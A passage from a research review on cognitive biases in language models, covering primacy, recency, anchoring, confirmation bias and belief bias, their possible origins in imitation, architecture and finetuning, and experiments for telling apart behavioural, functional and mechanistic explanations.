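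Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the same training that encourages sycophancy may make models give too much weight to contrary advice. But sycophancy towards the adviser cannot explain why Gemma changed its answer much less often when that answer was visible to it.

### One belief behind many biases

If confirmation bias has several separable parts in a model, other biases might too. In *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research* (2023), Aileen Oeberst and Roland Imhoff argue that many separately named biases in people come from a basic prior belief combined with a general tendency to process information in ways that fit one's beliefs.

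One such belief is "I make correct assessments of the world". A football supporter who holds it sees that a balanced match report differs from his own impression and concludes that the reporter is against his team. Psychologists call this the hostile media bias. He also rates himself as less biased than others, which they call the bias blind spot. Oeberst and Imhoff argue that both biases reflect the same belief and the same way of processing information, measured with different questions. The belief "I am good" likewise leads people to take credit for their successes and to rate themselves above average. On this account, people can show these biases without wanting to think well of themselves, as long as they hold the belief.

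To fit this account, a model would need something that functions as such a belief and can be detected independently of the biases it is supposed to explain. The model would also need to treat information in a way that favours that belief. Finally, biases that stem from the same belief should become stronger or weaker together, since otherwise the belief explains no more than a list of separate habits would.

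Belief bias in syllogisms fits the first two requirements fairly well, with knowledge about roses as the prior belief. But most of the beliefs in Oeberst and Imhoff's scheme are about oneself or one's group. The closest thing to "I make correct assessments" in these experiments is Gemma's extra confidence in visible answers that the prompt presented as its own. If a person with that belief gets contrary advice from an adviser of doubtful quality, they should conclude that the adviser is wrong. Gemma gave contrary advice about twice as much weight as it should have, even when its own answer was visible, so it had something like the belief but didn't show the belief-consistent processing that is supposed to follow from it.

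Oeberst and Imhoff's account also predicts that anything that interrupts belief-consistent processing will reduce all the biases it produces. One way to interrupt it is to tell people to consider the opposite, and a similar instruction helped most models in the number game. An experimenter could give one model that instruction in the number game, in syllogisms and in the test with latitudes. If the model got better at finding rules but its belief bias and its tendency to stick with visible answers didn't change, these would be separate tendencies in that model, whether or not they are separate in people.

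## Where the regularities come from

Tendencies that change independently of each other may also have different origins. A model that favours the first of two web pages might have learned this from human writing, where the main point often comes first. Training might have rewarded it for making good use of early text. The design of the network might give early text an advantage before training. Or developers might have introduced the preference in finetuning. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they support different readings of the claim that the model has a bias.

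### Copying people

The usual explanation is imitation. The people who wrote the training text made errors of judgement, and a model that learns to predict their words also learns to predict their errors. By itself, this supports only the behavioural reading. For example, a model may simply have memorised the published answers to a psychology experiment. The functional reading would also be true if the model had picked up a general habit from the text, such as defending whichever side an essay began with. Imitation gives little reason to accept the mechanistic reading, because people write down their conclusions far more often than the processes that led to them.

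In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) reject the view that models merely mirror their training data. One of their reasons is that biases in models are typically stronger than in the data or the people who produced it. But copying alone can exaggerate a bias. If 70 per cent of writers prefer one option, a model that has learned this exactly gives that option a probability of 0.7. A program that always picks the model's most probable answer will then choose that option every time.

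Their other examples are biases that the training text probably didn't contain. Models prefer text written by models to text written by people. In selection tasks, models have developed biases towards invented social groups, even though the experimenters controlled the candidates' actual quality. This is better evidence against pure imitation, but a model could still have copied a general habit of stereotyping and applied it to new groups. A more direct test is to train a model on material that contains no human judgements.

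### Training on random nouns

In *Lost in the Middle* (2025, not the 2023 paper of that name), Salvatore, Wang and Zhang did this with GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B, all small by current standards. They trained the models from random parameters on 100,000 lists of 64 randomly chosen nouns, so the models never processed any prose.

One task was free recall, as in Murdock's experiment. The experimenters shuffled the target answers so that training favoured no position. The models recalled nearly every noun, but they strongly tended to begin with the first one and continue in order. Psychologists count this as a form of primacy, although here it appears in the order of recall rather than its accuracy.

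In the other task, called running span, a marker at the end of the list signaled that the model should reproduce only the last few nouns. The number varied at random from one to seven, so the last noun was part of the answer in every trial, the fourth-last in four sevenths of trials, and the seventh-last in one seventh. Models trained on this task showed recency.

The experimenters then trained models on both tasks together. The two GPT-2 models now produced a U-shaped curve like Murdock's. Llama still recalled almost everything, but it began recalling from both ends of the list.

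These results are evidence against pure imitation. The nouns are human words, but random lists of them contain no opinions, arguments or order effects for a model to copy, so recency can arise without human prose. Models trained on ordinary text might still have learned it from people, but a recency effect is no longer evidence that they did.

The recency came from the task, which asked about late nouns more often. Salvatore and colleagues point out that psychologists have explained human recency in a similar way. In news articles, emails and social media posts, recent information is more likely to come up again, so a memory that favours it is usually useful. This explanation supports the functional reading, because training can create a lasting disposition that serves the same function as the human one. It implies that people and models show recency for the same reason, but not necessarily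 through the same process, since different processes can meet the same demand. Favouring late items would be an error only in a new task where they deserve no extra weight.

Primacy is harder to explain by the task. Because the target answers were shuffled, a model that had learned them perfectly would be equally likely to put any noun first. Salvatore and colleagues describe the U-shape as an optimal adaptation to the tasks under the network's constraints, and those constraints must explain much of the primacy effect.

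They therefore tested free recall in two other kinds of network. A recurrent network, which takes in a list one item at a time and carries information forward, showed strong primacy. T5, which processes each item using both earlier and later items, was about equally likely to start recall at any position in the list. This suggests that processing a list in one direction contributes to primacy, though the two networks also differ in other ways.

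At each layer of a one-way transformer, attention gives each position information from itself and earlier positions. The share from each is called an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. In many models, the first few tokens receive a very large share even when they mean little. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks.

Salvatore and colleagues disrupted attention throughout the layers (the stages of the network) that had an attention sink, meaning that the first token drew more than 80 per cent of the attention on average. Free recall became worse, most of all for the first noun. In the combined task, the GPT-2 models lost their U-shape, but running span did not change significantly. Disrupting whole layers could do more damage than removing the sink alone, but a further experiment makes the sink a likely cause. Disrupting attention at the first token harmed recall across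 the whole list, while doing so at any other position harmed recall only nearby. The sink therefore seems to help the model retrieve the whole list, not just the first item.

The U-shape also appeared when the models had to fill gaps in sequences of random symbols, a task closer to ordinary next-token prediction. The U-shape was again much weaker in Llama. When the gaps could come from anywhere in the sequence, removing the sinks made both GPT-2 models worse but did not significantly affect Llama. The role of sinks may therefore depend on the model.

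### An attempted proof that bias is inevitable

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue in *Bias by Necessity* that causal masking makes primacy, anchoring and dependence on order mathematically unavoidable in models that generate one token at a time.

The argument starts from the total attention each position receives. Suppose each of three tokens spreads its attention evenly over the positions available to it.

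| | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From token 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| From token 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Total received | 1.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The totals fall from left to right because early tokens are available to more positions. With several layers, each total is multiplied by the number of layers. So far the argument is correct.

But Wu and colleagues also state a general lemma that an earlier position always receives more total attention than a later one. The lemma holds whether or not attention is even, and requires only causal masking, non-negative weights, and at least one token that gives some attention to an earlier one.

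A three-token example refutes the claim. Let token 3 attend only to token 2, and let tokens 1 and 2 attend only to themselves. This meets all the conditions, but the totals are 1, 2 and 0, so position 2 receives more attention than position 1. The proof compares two positions by cancelling the attention they receive from later tokens, but this is valid only if those tokens always give both positions the same amount. In a real transformer the weights are never exactly zero, but if very small numbers replace the zeros, position 2 still receives much more than position 1.

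The first theorem, which Wu and colleagues call the inevitability of primacy bias, establishes much less than its name suggests. It states that for some input, some reordering changes the probability of some output. It doesn't show that the model favours early items, or by how much, and a model that always favoured the last page would satisfy it. One of its assumptions is that the output depends on position, which is already close to the conclusion. The proof also doesn't show that the reordering should have made no difference, so a model can satisfy the theorem by distinguishing "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", which isn't a bias.

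According to the second theorem, an answer must contain some information about an irrelevant number that comes before the question. Even if this were true, it would not establish anchoring, because the answer could move away from the number instead of towards it. Wu and colleagues roughly estimate the minimum at 3.2 nats for a typical model, but this is impossible in their own experiment, which used two anchors for each question. An answer can contain at most ln 2, or 0.69, nats of information about which of two equally likely anchors came up.

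The third theorem concerns how many runs it takes to remove order effects by averaging a model's answers over every possible order. Ten documents would take millions of runs. A random sample of orders gives an approximate average, and by the paper's formula, 2,500 runs would keep the typical error within 0.01 even in the worst case. If a program instead sorts the documents alphabetically before the model receives them, the user's order cannot affect the answer and one run is enough, though the document that comes first in the alphabet might still have an advantage. With two web pages, averaging over both orders takes only two runs.

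The experiments in the same paper are better evidence of primacy than the theorems. In 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier, a misleading number had less effect on an estimate the later it appeared in an eight-sentence passage. Similarly, in a study with 289 human participants, an anchor had more influence when it came before some background information than after it.

Wu and colleagues present the human result as confirmation of their theory because they predicted an effect of 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations and report one of 0.52. However, the averages they give for the two groups (0.51 and 0.68, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.23) imply an effect of about 0.79. The prediction also depends little on the language models, since the part of the formula that uses the figure fitted to them comes to only 0.05 and the rest comes from a scaling constant taken from earlier anchoring research.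 The result supports primacy in people but does not show that it has the same cause as in models.

### What reaches the final token

The total attention a token receives is a poor measure of its influence, because the model calculates the next token at the final position. An earlier token's influence depends on how much of its information reaches that position.

With one layer and even attention, the final token of three draws a third of its information from each. A second layer changes this. Token 2 has by then absorbed some of token 1, so drawing on token 2 also brings in more of token 1. Its share becomes

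1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.61

Transformers also have residual connections, which let each position keep part of its previous state instead of replacing it with the output of attention. If every position keeps half of its previous state, the final position retains much more information from its own token.

| | Share of token 1 | Share of token 2 | Share of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
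| Two layers, attention only | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Two layers, keeping half | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The last row is already U-shaped, although nobody has trained anything.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived the general formula for this effect and tested it on an untrained network with 24 layers and 2,048 positions. The test measured how much a slight change to the input at each position changed the final state. The resulting ranking of positions had a correlation of 0.99 with the theory's prediction. Removing the network's usual method of encoding word order made almost no difference. A trained version of the same network kept the overall U-shape but had evidently learned to add sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents.

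This is good evidence that architecture contributes to the U-shape, but it doesn't directly explain recency in judgements about documents. In the theory, the extra influence at the end belongs to the very last token. If a prompt ends with a question, that token is part of the question, not the last document. Chowdhury also states that his measure does not capture retrieval accuracy and that training might overcome the pattern. The small position effects in some newer deployed models suggest that training often does overcome it.

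Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, reach similar conclusions without assuming that attention is spread evenly. They assume instead that a later position never gives a larger share of its attention to any opening stretch of text than an earlier position does. In the trained models they checked, exceptions were rare and tiny. Under this assumption, adding a layer can move influence towards earlier positions but never towards later ones. Stronger residual connections counteract this shift, as do methods of encoding word order that favour nearby tokens.

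They do not claim that every network must have a U-shape, so their result is compatible with the case that refutes the lemma in *Bias by Necessity*. That case meets their assumption, yet all the influence on token 3 stays with token 2 however many layers there are, if attention is the only route. An earlier theory without residual connections predicted that influence would collapse onto the first token in very deep networks. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the new theory reduced the average error in predicting each position's influence by about 85 per cent.

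Architecture may also help produce attention sinks. When a position averages over many unrelated tokens, their values partly cancel, so the typical size of the result falls with the square root of the number of tokens. In an untrained network, the result at position 100 is about a tenth of its size at position 1. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports training small networks from scratch with a correction for this imbalance, and concludes that the imbalance is a cause of the sinks that appear after pretraining.

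Trained models can strongly favour words in certain positions, whatever the text means. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured how much each of ten consecutive words contributed to four models' predictions of the next one. Scrambling the words left the pattern across positions almost unchanged. The last two words accounted for about 30 to 40 per cent of the total contribution in the early layers, and the final layer depended almost entirely on the last word. Early words had a small advantage, which shrank in later layers.

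These patterns could come from training rather than architecture. In ordinary text, the latest word is usually a good clue to the next, so training would reward a preference for recent words. A model that learned this preference from ordinary text would still have it when tested on scrambled passages.

An architectural cause supports the functional reading if the tendency survives training and appears across tasks. It does not support the mentalistic reading, because a network with random parameters has no beliefs that could produce its U-shape. Whether it supports the mechanistic reading depends on what causes the tendency in people. Wu and colleagues attribute primacy in people to rehearsal and long-term storage, and neither resembles the mixing of states in an untrained transformer.

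### A network without attention

Mamba is a type of language model that uses no attention. It keeps a fixed set of numbers, its state, and updates it with each token. For a single number, the rule is

new state = A × old state + B × input

If A and B are both one half, this is the running average that gave late inputs more weight. Mamba has many such numbers and recalculates A and B for each token, so it can keep some information for a long time and discard the rest quickly.

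In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave a model of this type between 8 and 128 short statements, such as "Mike likes Sara", and then asked it to complete one of them. The model was more accurate for statements near the start and end of the list than for those in the middle. *Bias by Necessity*, published the following year, nevertheless describes position bias in such models as untested.

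Airlangga and colleagues attribute the recency effect to decay. Each update shrinks what Mamba's state retains of earlier tokens, and the latest statements have been through the fewest updates. As decay would predict, inserting random words before the question lowered accuracy, especially for the latest statements. Mamba thus has, in a limited sense, a past that fades, which is one of the things critics say language models lack, though it fades with each token rather than each second.

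To explain primacy, the experimenters looked for parts of the model's state that retained most of their contents to the end of the list. When they blocked the first statement from entering these parts, the model became much worse at recalling it. Blocking it from the same number of randomly chosen parts made little difference. Primacy in this model therefore depends on a kind of long-term store, not on attention sinks.

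GPT-2, the recurrent network and Mamba all show primacy and process text in one direction, so one-way processing is a more plausible common factor than attention. But the effect seems to come from a different mechanism in each, which is a reason for caution about the mechanistic reading, because even two language models with the same curve may not share a process. The Mamba experiment also cannot rule out the other sources, because the model was trained on ordinary text. The input mattered too, as the dip in the middle was deeper when every statement used the same verb.

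### Swapping the finetuning data

Early evidence pointed to finetuning as a source of biases. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with versions finetuned on instructions or human feedback. One test gave models invalid arguments, some with unbelievable conclusions and others that used invented words. The original GPT-3 correctly rejected those with unbelievable conclusions 4 percentage points more often than those with invented words, while a finetuned successor did so 65 points more often. With finetuning, the gap rose from 3 to 39 points for T5 and from 5 to 31 for Mistral 7B.

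The preference for a certain gain over a larger but risky one also grew in all three families. The results were mixed for the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product changes people's choice between two others.

These models are now several generations old, and low scores before finetuning have more than one explanation. A pretrained model that calls every argument valid shows no belief bias, but only because it isn't doing the task. The experimenters also had to measure the two kinds of model differently. They compared the probabilities that pretrained models gave to fixed answers, but usually had finetuned models write their choice.

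In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) designed an experiment to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose official finetuned versions differed in some of their biases. They finetuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other model's. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, and this gave them 12 finetuned models. They tested each one for 32 biases, 30 of them from the tests by Malberg and colleagues.

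Models had more similar bias scores when they shared a pretrained model than when they shared finetuning data. If the finetuning data determined the biases, we would expect the reverse. The table gives the average distance between the models' sets of 32 scores.

| Models grouped by | Distance within a group | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Finetuning data | 1.24 | 1.28 |
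| Chance | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Pretraining had a statistically significant effect in this experiment and mattered more than the choice of finetuning data, but it left most of the differences between models unexplained. On a standard measure of separation, where 0 means no separation and 1 means completely distinct groups, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10 and grouping by finetuning data scored 0.03.

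Chance in training accounts for some of these regularities. When the experimenters finetuned each of the two models on its original data, the average scores over three seeds correlated at only 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the official versions. The bias profile of a single finetuned model is therefore a rather unreliable guide to what its pretraining produced.

The experiment also used small, older models and a form of finetuning that trains relatively few parameters. T5 and OLMo differ in both architecture and training text, so grouping results by pretrained model does not separate the two influences. The same pattern appeared in publicly available versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, whose architectures are much more alike, so architecture alone is less likely to explain the result. But the main experiment swapped collections of instructions and answers, and did not test training on people's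 preferences between answers, which is the more likely source of sycophancy.

Finetuning can still make a bias visible. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compares pretrained and finetuned models on seven biases triggered by cues in the prompt, such as a suggested answer. In four of five model families, the pretrained version changed its answer only 0.2 to 4 per cent as often as the finetuned one. The pretrained models already had a weak internal pattern related to these cues, and finetuning made it three to five times as strong.

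This doesn't contradict *Planted in Pretraining*, which mainly compares finetuned models with one another. Finetuning of almost any kind may teach a model to respond to what a prompt suggests, while pretraining influences which biases then appear. The two stages are also not always separate. The developers of Qwen, the model family that was the exception, used finetuned models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it.

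Pretraining can also influence finetuning through reward models. Developers often use these models to score answers during finetuning, and they build them from pretrained models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built from Gemma and Llama differed in how they ranked words related to agency and communion (roughly, personal achievement and concern for others). The gap narrowed during training on people's preferences but did not close. These differences are in values, but cognitive biases could be passed on in the same way.

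Finetuning doesn't always increase bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites research in which intuitive errors found in earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT. Whether finetuning increases or reduces a bias, the change supports at least the behavioural reading, and also the functional reading if it carries over to new wordings and tasks. Training for approval is the most likely source of anything resembling a motive, but it only weakly supports the mentalistic reading, because a model can learn to produce answers that people approve of without wanting their approval.

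### Accurate use of a bad sample

Language models may show some biases because they use the samples they receive accurately, both in training and in the prompt, without checking where those samples came from or whether they are valid. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) proposes this explanation, applying to models an idea that the psychologist Klaus Fiedler developed for people.

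Repeated information is a simple example. Suppose a reliable report should multiply the odds on a claim by 3. Three independent reports should multiply them by 27, but three websites that copied the same report should multiply them only by 3. A judge who counts each website separately applies the right rule but mistakes copies for independent reports.

Scholten and colleagues list other errors of this kind. A model may use information it has reason to think false, ignore how common something is, base decisions on frequency, or draw conclusions about individuals from figures for groups. They regard the last two as predictions that need much more testing. They also object that attributing biases to copied language only restates that biased text leads to biased output, and doesn't explain which biases appear or why they persist. Their account is more specific because it links each error to a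 particular defect in the sample.

The account fits part of confirmation bias well. In Wason's task, a student who tested only triples rising by two used the answers accurately but overlooked how she had chosen the triples.

Scholten and colleagues describe the error in the same way for people and models, but they deliberately assume very little about how models work inside. Their description is therefore not direct evidence for the mechanistic reading, in which people and models share a process. Their claim that models lack any means of checking information seems too strong. In the tests with retrieved documents, models rejected false claims more often when the claims were further from the truth, and Gemma treated its own visible answer differently from one attributed to another model.

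Order effects need a separate explanation, because a judge who used every item in a sample accurately would reach the same conclusion whatever order the items came in, even if the items were worthless.

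## What evidence would decide each reading of the claim

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (2026), Bessis, Wills and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified versions of six Polish criminal cases and asked them to rate the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. Each case had an incriminating part and an exonerating part. Both models gave higher ratings when the incriminating part came last. Judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and lay people had done the same with these cases in an earlier experiment.

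At least five explanations fit this result. It could be an artefact of the prompt's wording that disappears when someone rephrases the prompt. The models could be repeating a published experiment from their training text. They could be predicting how a person would answer, mistakes included. They could have a stable disposition to overweight the last piece of evidence, whatever the topic or the role they are playing. Or the same process could produce the error in both models and people.

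The explanations can overlap, since a shared process would also be a stable disposition, and a model may have acquired its dispositions from human text. But they predict different results in further tests:

| Test | Artefact of wording | Recitation | Imitation of people | Stable disposition | Shared process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase and counterbalancing | Effect disappears or changes direction | Effect lasts while the problem is recognisable | Effect remains | Effect remains | Effect remains |
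| New problems, absent from training data | No consistent effect | Effect disappears | Effect remains if people's answers are predictable | Effect remains | Effect remains |
| Comparison with human errors, also under load or delay | No match | Match with published results only | Match where text reveals how people err | No match needed | Detailed match, including changes under load |
| Transfer to other tasks | None | None | Follows what people do in each task | Same tendency wherever it has the same role | Same tendency wherever people use the process |
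| Changed training data | Little change | Effect disappears without the publication | Effect weakens without human judgements | Depends on how the disposition arose | Depends on how the process arose |
| Intervention on internal activations | No general cause to find | Blocking recall removes the effect | Predictions about people change too | One cause controls the effect across tasks | That cause works as the human process does |

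An artefact would undermine even the behavioural reading, because the pattern would not recur in other versions of the test. Recitation and imitation are compatible with the behavioural reading but do not support the functional one. A stable disposition would make the functional reading true, and a shared process would make the mechanistic reading true. None of the five explanations involves belief or experience, so the mentalistic reading needs further evidence.

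### Counting biased answers

The large surveys mostly report how often or how strongly models give biased answers, which doesn't separate the five explanations. It may not even separate bias from noise. In the survey of 30 biases in 20 models, Malberg and colleagues usually scored a pair of answers by

score = ± (a₁ − a₂) / the larger of a₁ and a₂

where a₁ is the answer without the biasing element, a₂ is the answer with it, and a positive score means a shift in the human direction. A budget of 60 per cent instead of 40 scores 0.33. Without regard to sign, the models' average scores were between 0.32 and 0.41. A program that chose answers at random scored 0.54, higher than any of the models, because two random answers usually differ. Its signed scores averaged about zero, so only the signed scores can show a bias.

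Most of the models' signed scores were in the human direction, but the scores for two biases were strongly in the opposite direction. People tend to prefer the status quo, and investors tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen (the disposition effect). In both tests, the models on average preferred change, which neither imitation nor a shared process predicts.

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and classified nearly 2.9 million responses. Average rates of biased answers ranged from 17.8 to 57.3 per cent. These rates are hard to interpret because the survey did not compare them with rates for the same questions without the biasing element. A program that chose at random between a biased and an unbiased answer would give the biased one half the time.

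Some answers that count as biased may be correct. In the survey's example of representativeness, one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, the other dress trousers and a shirt. Picking the well-dressed person as the therapist counts as biased, on the grounds that either is equally likely to be the therapist. But clothes are evidence of a person's job. If half of electricians and 2 per cent of therapists wear overalls, and the rest dress smartly, the odds that the well-dressed person is the therapist are 49 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects went wrong by ignoring the proportion of each profession in the pool, which this example doesn't include.

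Some models rarely showed confirmation bias in the survey. Phi-4 gave biased answers to about 1 per cent of the confirmation questions and QwQ-32B-preview to about 10 per cent. In the number game, however, a later version of QwQ-32B mostly tested triples that fitted the rule it had guessed. These results are compatible because the survey tests how a model responds to the user's view rather than its own. In the survey's example, a user with a fever thinks it is "probably the flu", a doctor suspects strep throat, and the model must say which medicine to ask for. A low score therefore mainly shows that a model does not defer to the user's view.

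*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), separates questions about preferences from questions about beliefs. In one preference question, the respondent receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000. In a second version, the respondent receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer a choice between ending with $1,500 for certain and having an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first version and gamble in the second, which violates expected utility theory, the standard norm for choices under risk.

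The experimenters asked 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier, six preference questions and ten belief questions, 100 times each. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the preference questions and mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions. The figures were four and eight for Claude 3 Opus, three and eight for GPT-4, and three and five for Llama 3 70B. Larger and newer models tended to be more human-like about preferences and more rational about beliefs, a pattern that a single count of biased answers would hide.

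Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power improve their beliefs. Recitation could produce the same contrast, because the prompts used the published questions. Articles about the belief questions explain the right answer, while articles about the preference questions are best known for reporting what most people choose. A model that had absorbed these articles would answer the belief questions rationally and the preference questions as most people do.

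Two other tasks in the paper are less open to this objection. In one, models forecast a randomly varying series from a chart of its past values. The correct forecast depends on the particular series, so a memorised answer would help little. The smaller models GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash treated the series as more persistent than it was, as people do. If a series varies around 0 and keeps 40 per cent of its current value on average, the best forecast after a 10 is 4. Someone who thinks it keeps 70 per cent will forecast 7, giving the latest value too much weight. The larger models estimated persistence about correctly. The other task asked how much to invest in a stock, and larger models were closer to people in how much the visual impression of its price chart affected them. Recitation alone therefore doesn't explain the contrast, though only six of the 12 models could process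 charts.

Bini and colleagues also told the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. If the models' answers had been human-like only because the models were playing an ordinary person, this instruction should have removed most of the effect. It made their answers only modestly more rational.

### New wordings and new problems

Rewording and counterbalancing, as in Fitch's four versions of a prompt, mainly test for artefacts. Bessis and colleagues tried four sets of instructions, one of which told the model to take its time and reason carefully. In GPT-4o this instruction reduced the order effect by 0.32 points on the ten-point scale, but an effect remained with all four sets, so the effect does not depend on one choice of instructions.

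*R.U.Psycho?* (2025) tested models on the trolley problem, in which a person can divert a runaway trolley, and on an equivalent story about an aeroplane. Most models gave inconsistent answers when the story changed. Their original answers may have been artefacts, or the models may have been repeating what people usually write about trolleys. An experimenter also has to check that the new version doesn't add relevant information. Knipper and colleagues found that more detailed prompts reduced availability bias by up to 14.9 per cent and increased overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by character, by up to 8.8 per cent, but some of the added details were facts about the scenario that should change a reasonable answer.

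Models may recite memorized answers to tests borrowed from psychology. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024) warns that problems in the style of Kahneman and Tversky may be in the training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that 21 models could recall items from well-known psychological questionnaires, apply the scoring and adjust their answers to reach a target score. *GenPT* (2026) found strong evidence that image-processing models had been trained on the pictures used in projective tests, in which people interpret ambiguous scenes.

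Memorised answers can also hide a bias. According to *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), the latest commercial models no longer make the bias-related errors on classic tests that earlier studies reported. The models may reason better, or they may have memorised the answers, and the classic tests can't show which.

The best-known of these problems is about Linda, who is described as concerned with social justice. Many people judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) describes a test for whether a model relies on her name. The model tries another problem after seeing the Linda problem as an example, then tries the same problem again with "Bob" in the example. If the name doesn't matter, the number of problems the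 model solves only with the Linda example should be about the same as the number it solves only with the Bob example.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes that paraphrase deals with word-for-word memorisation, but that only new material can detect knowledge a model has pieced together from many texts. *Meaningless is better* (2024) reports that Gaurav Suri and colleagues wrote a new problem of the Linda type for this reason, and that GPT-3.5 still made the error. This is evidence against word-for-word recitation, though only in one old model.

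A statistical check can help when writing new problems is impractical. In a memorised text, the first few words allow a model to predict the rest almost with certainty. *Centaur* (2024), a study that trained a model on a large collection of psychology experiments, describes a method that adds up the logarithms of the words' probabilities and fits the curve

f(x) = −A(1 − e^(−Bx))

to the running total. A large B means that the curve soon flattens, which suggests memorisation. The method found no sign of it in that collection. But it only tests whether a model recognises the prompt, and a model can know from textbooks how people behave in an experiment without having met the exact instructions.

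### Matching people's errors

If people and models share a process, they should make the same mistakes on the same problems. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave seven older models 12 classic tasks, ten times each, and separated the errors that people typically make from other errors. GPT-3.5 made the typical human error in 21.7 per cent of its answers and some other error in 44.1 per cent. For GPT-4 the figures were 4.2 and 15.0 per cent. Claude 2 had the largest share of human-like errors, at a little over a third of its mistakes, so counting every wrong answer as a bias would have meant getting the cause wrong in most cases.

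*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested models on situations where either of two independent causes could produce an effect, as when rain or a sprinkler could wet a lawn. Someone who finds the lawn wet and then learns that it rained has less reason to think the sprinkler was on. People lower their estimate too little, and they also tend to treat the two causes as if one made the other more likely. Most models did neither, and typically lowered their estimates much more than people did. Neither imitation nor a shared process explains most models' results on these tests.

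*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 46 models on everyday reasoning problems and argues that they share mechanisms. People and models made similar errors on individual problems, and in some cases changing a single word altered the answers of both. Matching errors on individual problems are much stronger evidence of shared mechanisms than similar averages, but imitating human text would also produce them wherever that text reveals which problems mislead people.

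In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) examined wrong answers to puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule that the solver must apply to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model searched for small edits to a correct program that would make the program produce exactly that answer. It found such edits for about half of people's errors and 51 to 63 per cent of the tested models' errors.

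People and models both tended to apply rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. But a puzzle's difficulty for people correlated with its difficulty for a model at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the correlations in difficulty between models were 0.49 to 0.82.

The experimenters also varied how much GPT-OSS-120B reasoned. The programs behind its errors were shorter than control programs by 18.6 per cent at high reasoning effort, 23.3 per cent at medium and 29.3 per cent at low, as one would expect if simple rules save effort. Psychologists can put people under a similar load with a time limit or a second task, but LeGris and colleagues did not, so nobody knows whether people's errors on these puzzles would change in the same way.

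Their results on order show how load can test an explanation. When people's rules fitted only some of the examples, they fitted the first ones in 41.0 per cent of cases and the last ones in 17.0 per cent (on the puzzles with hand-written solutions). LeGris and colleagues suggest that people work through the examples in order and stop early. If a model does this too, and stops earlier when it reasons less, the advantage of the first examples should be greatest at low effort. But GPT-OSS-120B's rules fitted the first examples more often only at high effort (36.1 per cent, against 21.8 per cent for the last), and at medium effort they fitted the last examples more often. Qwen3.5-27B showed no consistent difference. The same pattern in people and in one setting of a model is therefore weak evidence of a shared process.

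### Changing the model

It is hard to tell from a model's answers alone whether it has a human bias or only imitates people who do, because the answers would be much the same. Experimenters can learn more by changing what the model learns. Networks trained from scratch on random nouns showed order effects, even though they had no human judgements to imitate. Experiments that swapped finetuning data showed that pretraining influences many biases more than the choice of instructions does. To test directly for recitation, experimenters could train two copies of a model, one with the articles about a particular experiment and one without, and compare their answers to that experiment.

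Another useful test is whether removing a bias in one task also removes it in another. If training a model to ignore the order of evidence in guilt ratings also removed its order effect in medical questions, the two effects would probably have a common cause. If only the guilt ratings changed, the effects would be separate dispositions, even if they shared a name.

The most direct method is to change a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each stage while it processes a prompt. Huang and colleagues tried this in *CogBias* with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They averaged the activations for prompts that encouraged a bias and for prompts that discouraged it, and took the difference, v. They then steered the models by subtracting a multiple of it from the activations h while the models answered:

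new h = h − α × v

With the best settings, this reduced the share of biased responses by 26 to 32 per cent.

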